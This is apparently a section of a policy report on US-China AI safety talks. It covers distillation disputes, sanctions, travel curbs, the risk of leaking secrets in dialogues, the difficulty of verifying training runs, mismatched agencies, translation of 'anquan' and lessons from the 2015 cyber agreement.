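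At least four of the six companies have taken part in international safety work. Z.ai and MiniMax signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, someone from StepFun signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai, and Alibaba staff contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus. Sanctions on these companies would make American developers more reluctant to work with them on safety.

The dispute also complicates measures that would otherwise be uncontroversial. The IDAIS scientists in London wanted developers to check users' identities so that criminals could not misuse powerful models. The same checks would keep out Chinese companies that distil those models, so a Chinese official could reasonably question the motive behind an American proposal for identity checks.

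Kimmel would leave disputes like this one to economic negotiators, but that has been harder since September, when those negotiators took over the AI talks as well. Still, the accusation did not stop the two governments from talking: the first AI exchange and the Washington summit both took place within weeks of the advisory. The dispute may also matter less over time. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, argued that models built this way may not keep up as companies get better at detecting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

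### Sanctions on institutes that take part

On 25 March 2025, the US Commerce Department added 80 organisations from China and elsewhere to its Entity List (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Further Restricts China’s Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities*, 2025). One of them was the Beijing Academy of AI, which had co-hosted the red-lines meeting a year earlier and had just become a founding member of CnAISDA. The department accused it and 11 others of developing advanced AI, supercomputers and chips for users close to China's military industry, according to TechRepublic's *China’s AI Ambitions Curbed as US Cracks Down on Military-Linked Tech Firms*.

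The Beijing AI academy demanded that Washington remove it from the US Entity List, saying that its research was public and that it had been active in international dialogues on AI safety (Cheng, 2025, *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*). This does not answer the charge, because an institute can attend safety meetings and also work for the military. The Wire China's *Freezing China Out of Setting the Rules for AI* (2025) predicted that the listing would make international work on AI's risks harder.

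The listing seems to have had little effect on meetings. People from the academy contributed to the first Singapore Consensus a month after the listing, and the academy later signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. A joint test would be harder to arrange, because an American institute might need a licence to send the academy unpublished software.

Sanctions can also harm cooperation when they are mistakenly applied too broadly. In March 2026 the AI conference NeurIPS published a policy that appeared to bar papers from every institution in a large American sanctions database, which includes Chinese telecom companies and AI developers such as Megvii. On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology ended its funding for scholars attending the conference (*Statement*, 2026). NeurIPS then apologised, blamed a misunderstanding with its lawyers and corrected the text. The restriction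 applied only to a narrower list, which The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) describes as aimed at drug traffickers and terrorist groups.

NeurIPS reversed its decision within four days, but three weeks later Chinese professional bodies were still calling for a boycott, and some Chinese scientists had refused to review papers. Organisers of a dialogue could avoid a similar mistake by getting legal advice on each institution before sending invitations.

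### Travel limits and access to models

Dialogues also depend on researchers being able to travel. In 2025, Chinese authorities advised leading AI founders and researchers to avoid the US. By May 2026, some staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval to travel abroad, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. In September, Beijing also began to require approval for the spouses and children of some executives, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Both articles rely on unnamed sources.

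The same month, new rules took effect that let the authorities stop citizens who are thought to endanger China's industrial or technological security from leaving the country (AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026)). In the best-known case so far, the authorities barred two co-founders of the AI company Manus, which had moved from China to Singapore, from leaving China while they investigated its sale to Meta.

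Beijing appears to want to keep know-how from leaking, and American officials have similar fears. In 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. American restrictions can also limit what foreign scientists work on. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to its Fable and Mythos models. It later lifted the order for Fable 5 but kept Mythos 5 restricted to approved American users, so a Chinese scientist could not help test it even at an American laboratory.

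Visa problems kept some scientists away from the Pugwash conferences, but there seems to be no published case of a named participant missing an AI safety dialogue because of a visa refusal or travel ban. Such cases would be easy to overlook, since someone who expects a refusal may decline the invitation. The travel rules probably matter most for company staff, who already rarely attended these meetings.

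Organisers can work around some of these obstacles by meeting online or in China. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams met online during the pandemic, and foreign delegates joined CnAISDA's closed discussion in Shanghai in July 2026. If more meetings move to China, however, Chinese hosts will have more say over who attends, and some Americans will have to explain the trip to their employers.

### What experts can discuss without leaking secrets

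Officials who let their experts attend still have to worry about what the experts might reveal. IAPS distinguishes two kinds of leak. One is proliferation, in which participants share knowledge that helps a rival build more powerful or dangerous systems. The other is unintended disclosure, in which they reveal how capable their own country's systems are.

Proliferation is hard to avoid because some safety methods also make a model more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. This reduces harmful behaviour but also makes the model better at doing what its owner wants, including weapons research. IAPS also notes that safety research into models' inner workings seems to have helped developers build models that can handle longer texts.

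Participants may reveal more than they intend, either while sharing something to win trust or by accident. Someone who mentions which research areas a company is investing in also reveals something about what it can already do. A rival that learns of a weakness, such as unreliable AI in a power grid, knows where to attack. A rival may also take greater risks once it is sure of its opponent's strength.

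Disclosure might make the AI race more or less dangerous. IAPS cites one formal model in which disclosure increases the danger and a later one in which it does so only if a small lead greatly improves a country's chance of winning. Both models rest on strong assumptions, so they're a poor basis for deciding what to discuss.

The study recommends topics that carry a low risk of either leak:

- how developers carry out safety practices that many experts already support, such as risk assessments and outside audits
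- what each country has learned from regulating AI, and which risks need international rules
- how accidents or misuse could lead to catastrophe, and what red lines should rule out
- technical methods that add little to a model's general abilities, such as detecting unusual behaviour or keeping several AI systems safe when they interact
- tests for skills that would help a model escape human oversight

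Most of the existing dialogues have stayed within this list, but the list covers only what is on the agenda. IAPS left out espionage against participants, the fear of which ended the nuclear laboratories' exchanges in 1999. It also did not try to judge how much leakage would be acceptable in exchange for a safer world.

That judgement became harder in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found previously unknown flaws in widely used software and would not be generally released. The company gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their systems, but no Chinese institution was among them, and its chief executive turned down a Chinese think tank's request for access. Chinese researchers argue that they can't assess a system they can't use. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says officials in Washington can easily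 take this argument as pressure to hand over sensitive technology.

MacCarthy and Schonander would keep access to American models off the agenda. Experts could instead test their own country's models for the same danger and compare methods. Even that may be difficult for cyberattacks. An American executive order of June 2026 sets up a classified test to decide which models need government review, and American officials could hardly explain the threshold to Chinese counterparts if it is secret. Asia Society thinks chemical, biological and nuclear misuse would be an easier place to start, since neither government wants such abilities to spread to others.

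### Why neither side can check the other's training runs

Training an AI model produces no signal comparable to the seismic waves from an underground nuclear test, which seismometers can record from another continent. Satellites can show how big a data centre is and suggest how much power it uses, but it looks much the same from outside whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

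A developer can also split the work between sites or rent chips abroad through an intermediary. America's November rule accounts for both by counting linked data centres together and covering indirect access, but it still relies on the chips' suppliers to find out who the customers are.

Even an accurate count of computing power could understate a model's capabilities. The American agencies say that distillation greatly shortens development and makes it cheaper. If so, a company could truthfully declare a small training run and still produce a very capable model. Better training methods have the same effect, so any threshold based on computing power would need regular revision.

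The partial checks that researchers have proposed, such as audits, spot checks on chip shipments and devices that record computing, would work best together. If the two governments promised to declare their largest training runs, for example, sales records would show roughly how many advanced chips each country has, recording devices would show how heavily the chips in known data centres had been used, and auditors could compare those readings with the companies' logs.

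Each check would miss something. Sales records do not include smuggled chips, which the Institute for Progress expected to provide about 7% of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027. The devices would miss undeclared data centres, and companies can falsify logs. A cheat would have to defeat all the checks at once, which is expensive for a very large training run but easier for a small one. Even then, the checks would tell inspectors roughly how much computing had gone into a model, but not what the model could do.

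The November rule will give the US government some of this information, because exporters must keep records of how foreign data centres check their customers. The Chinese government will get nothing similar about American companies, so these records can't be used to verify a mutual agreement.

Political will is also lacking. Kimmel discusses Plan A, a scenario in which the two countries declare their computing power and agree to pause AI training by 2029. He doubts that China would accept the openness this requires. While it is behind in nuclear weapons, China is building up its forces instead of negotiating limits, and he expects it to treat AI the same way.

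One way around the problem is to agree only on measures that nobody has to check. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls this "parallel" action. Each country adopts a safety measure because it wants to, tells the other about it, and keeps it whatever the other does. MacCarthy and Schonander see the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons as an example, because neither president made his commitment conditional on the other's. Parallel action can spread good testing methods, but it can't produce a pause in training, because each side would pause only if it believed that the other had too.

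### Agencies without counterparts

Even if both governments wanted an agreement, they could have trouble carrying it out. According to Asia Society, Xiao Qian's "expertise-authority gap" also exists inside each government, because the bodies that can test frontier models have little power.

Most of the US government's expertise in testing AI is at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI examines models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others under voluntary agreements and cannot stop a release. Its position is also weak. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told it to pause publishing its evaluations. The June executive order encourages but does not require developers to give the government up to 30 days' access before release.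 The National Security Agency, the cyber director's office and the Treasury all want a say in how such reviews work or in the talks with China.

In China, the internet regulator registers AI services and controls what they may say, the industry ministry writes technical standards, and the planning agency steers investment. The foreign ministry represents China abroad but cannot give orders to any of them. None of these bodies both evaluates frontier risks and can act on the results.

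CAISI has no obvious Chinese partner, because it is an agency and CnAISDA is a network. The delegations at the 2024 Geneva talks were also mismatched, and MacCarthy and Schonander blame this for the talks' drift into politics and trade. Asia Society argues that the channel did not outlast Biden's presidency mainly because both sides had too little technical knowledge. That seems doubtful, because a new president with little interest in AI safety talks could also have dropped a channel run by specialists.

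Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, a Politburo member with allies in the planning agency, have more influence than the officials who led the Geneva talks. But Bessent's staff is small, and the Treasury has little experience with AI. Each delegation needs senior officials who can make decisions and technical experts who can explain what those decisions would involve. The two governments could arrange this without changing their wider relations. Each could name one testing body to work with the other's.

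Asia Society hopes the dialogue will push both governments to build the institutions they lack, for instance by concentrating China's testing in a few of CnAISDA's members. It expects this to take at least one or two years. Turnover is another problem for the American side, because many of the officials involved will leave with the president in January 2029.

### One Chinese word for safety and security

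Chinese uses the same word, *anquan* (安全), for safety and security. English speakers usually use "safety" for protection from accidents and unintended harm, and "security" for protection from enemies such as thieves and spies. A Chinese official who speaks of "AI *anquan*" might mean stopping a model from escaping control, protecting it from foreign hackers, or keeping its answers politically acceptable.

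In Shanghai in July 2026, Xi called for AI that is "secure and controllable", in the translation Kimmel uses. If Xi used the word *anquan*, "safe and controllable" would be an equally good translation, and an American reading it would think of reliable systems. Kimmel warns that such terms can also refer to protecting China's own technology and national security from foreigners, and that an agreement is worth little if each side defines its terms differently.

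In its threat of November 2026, the commerce ministry promised to safeguard China's "sovereignty, security and development interests", a stock phrase in which "security" is *anquan*. The same word can therefore describe both the AI safety that the two governments hope to achieve together and what Beijing says it is defending against Washington.

Negotiators can often avoid the word. For example, a rule that one government must warn the other when an AI agent enters a system without permission means much the same in both languages. "Loss of control" is also less ambiguous, and Chinese standards already list it as a distinct risk. The ambiguity is worst in broad joint statements, where vague words help diplomats agree. A government that wants to withhold information can use "security" as an excuse in any language, so translation is not always to blame.

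### The 2015 agreement on commercial cyber theft

In September 2015, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two countries agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets through computer networks to benefit its companies. The agreement still allowed spying for political or military purposes. Kimmel calls it short-lived and unenforceable, because a violation depended on the thief's intent, which neither country trusted the other to judge.

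Others have judged the agreement less harshly. In June 2016 the American security company FireEye reported that break-ins by China-based groups had fallen sharply. But it dated the start of the decline to mid-2014, a year before the agreement, and pointed to causes such as Xi's military reforms and American pressure. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said that the number of attacks had dropped dramatically after the agreement, but that China was by then well outside its terms. China has denied such accusations.

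The agreement may therefore have reinforced a change that was already under way, then lost its effect as relations worsened. Sceptics can argue that theft fell mainly because of threats of sanctions, while supporters can answer that a few years of less theft were worth having. The public figures can't resolve this disagreement because they don't show what Chinese hackers would have done without the agreement.

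In their advisory on distillation, the American agencies said that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of what its companies were doing. Under an agreement worded like the 2015 one, Beijing could reply that being aware of something is not the same as knowingly supporting it. A promise about AI would be easier to judge if it concerned something visible. For example, each government could promise that, within 30 days of receiving evidence, it would shut down any service on its territory that sells false accounts for American or Chinese models.

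Other arrangements have failed because nobody used them when relations were bad. After Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, China suspended military talks and even talks on climate change. During the 2023 crisis over a Chinese balloon that had crossed the US, the American defence secretary tried to call his counterpart on a line set up for such crises, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. The new incident channel could also go unused when relations are bad. Routine use might help, because engineers who exchange minor reports every month have less need for a political decision before they answer the next one.

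### Should the two governments talk at all?

Some American critics think that talks mainly help Beijing. Kimmel describes a vocal camp of unnamed policymakers who say that China has every reason to concede little and that long negotiations delay changes it dislikes. They point to China's slow enforcement of earlier cyber and trade commitments, and conclude that an agreement would restrict only the side that complied. IAPS records another complaint, that Washington has to make concessions just to get China to talk, citing Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, and Republicans on the House committee on China.

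Another worry is that talks replace action. Kimmel concedes that both governments may have reasons "to want to talk but do nothing", because a dialogue gives them something to announce at a summit and makes them look responsible. Zhu Feng, head of the School of International Studies at Nanjing University, said after Shenzhen that nobody should have "excessive illusions" about what summits can change.

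McGuire wants tight export controls to keep America's lead as large as possible, but he also thinks dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. According to VOA, he told a panel that competition complicates any talks because China is close enough to believe it can catch up. MacCarthy and Schonander quote him as wanting agreements that would "place some constraints on China's development of AI" and "modest constraints" on American capabilities, which is more than many supporters of the talks ask for.

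MacCarthy and Schonander think he asks too much. They want experts from both governments to meet regularly and share how they test for a short list of dangers, including cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and failures in critical infrastructure. Neither side would have to give anything in return. Red lines and limits on releasing models could come later, if trust grew. They also would not press China to restrict its open-source models, because Beijing would see that as an attack on its industry.

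This plan answers several of the objections. If neither side makes promises, an honest country cannot lose by keeping them, and if export controls stay off the agenda, the US has less reason to delay them. Talks could start with the topics that respondents to Kimmel's small survey favoured for feasibility and value combined: AI-enabled weapons of mass destruction, biosecurity controls on models, misuse by non-state actors and nuclear risk.

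The plan's limited scope is also its weakness, because the two governments could exchange testing methods for years without either requiring its companies to use them. Critics describe this as talking instead of acting. McGuire's constraints would do more if they worked, but they would need verification that neither side can yet provide. It makes sense to begin with the narrow talks and judge them by whether domestic rules change.

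Evidence could settle some of the dispute:

| Sceptics' claim | What would support it | What happened by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Talks buy China time | Washington shelves a restriction to protect the AI dialogue | It issued the chip rule three days before a summit, though it had earlier held back controls under the trade truce |
| America pays for the talks | Washington makes a concession in return for a meeting | Neither government has announced one for the AI dialogue |
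| Only one side complies | Outside tests show that one country's developers skip checks that both promised | The two governments have not published any such promise |
| Talks replace action | Neither country tightens its own rules after exchanging practices | The talks are too new to judge, and most rules on frontier risks are voluntary in both countries |

The first claim looks weaker after November, at least for the AI dialogue. The trade truce did delay controls, but in exchange for minerals. Another test will be whether Washington carries out Bessent's threat to sanction companies for distillation while the AI talks continue.

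Other disagreements are about values or about a future that nobody can observe yet. Suppose sharing a test for biological risks made a catastrophe slightly less likely but also helped China's developers catch up by a month. Someone who most fears an AI system nobody can control would probably accept the trade, while someone who fears Chinese dominance more would refuse it. Better data on the size of each effect would help, but the two would still disagree about which outcome is worse.
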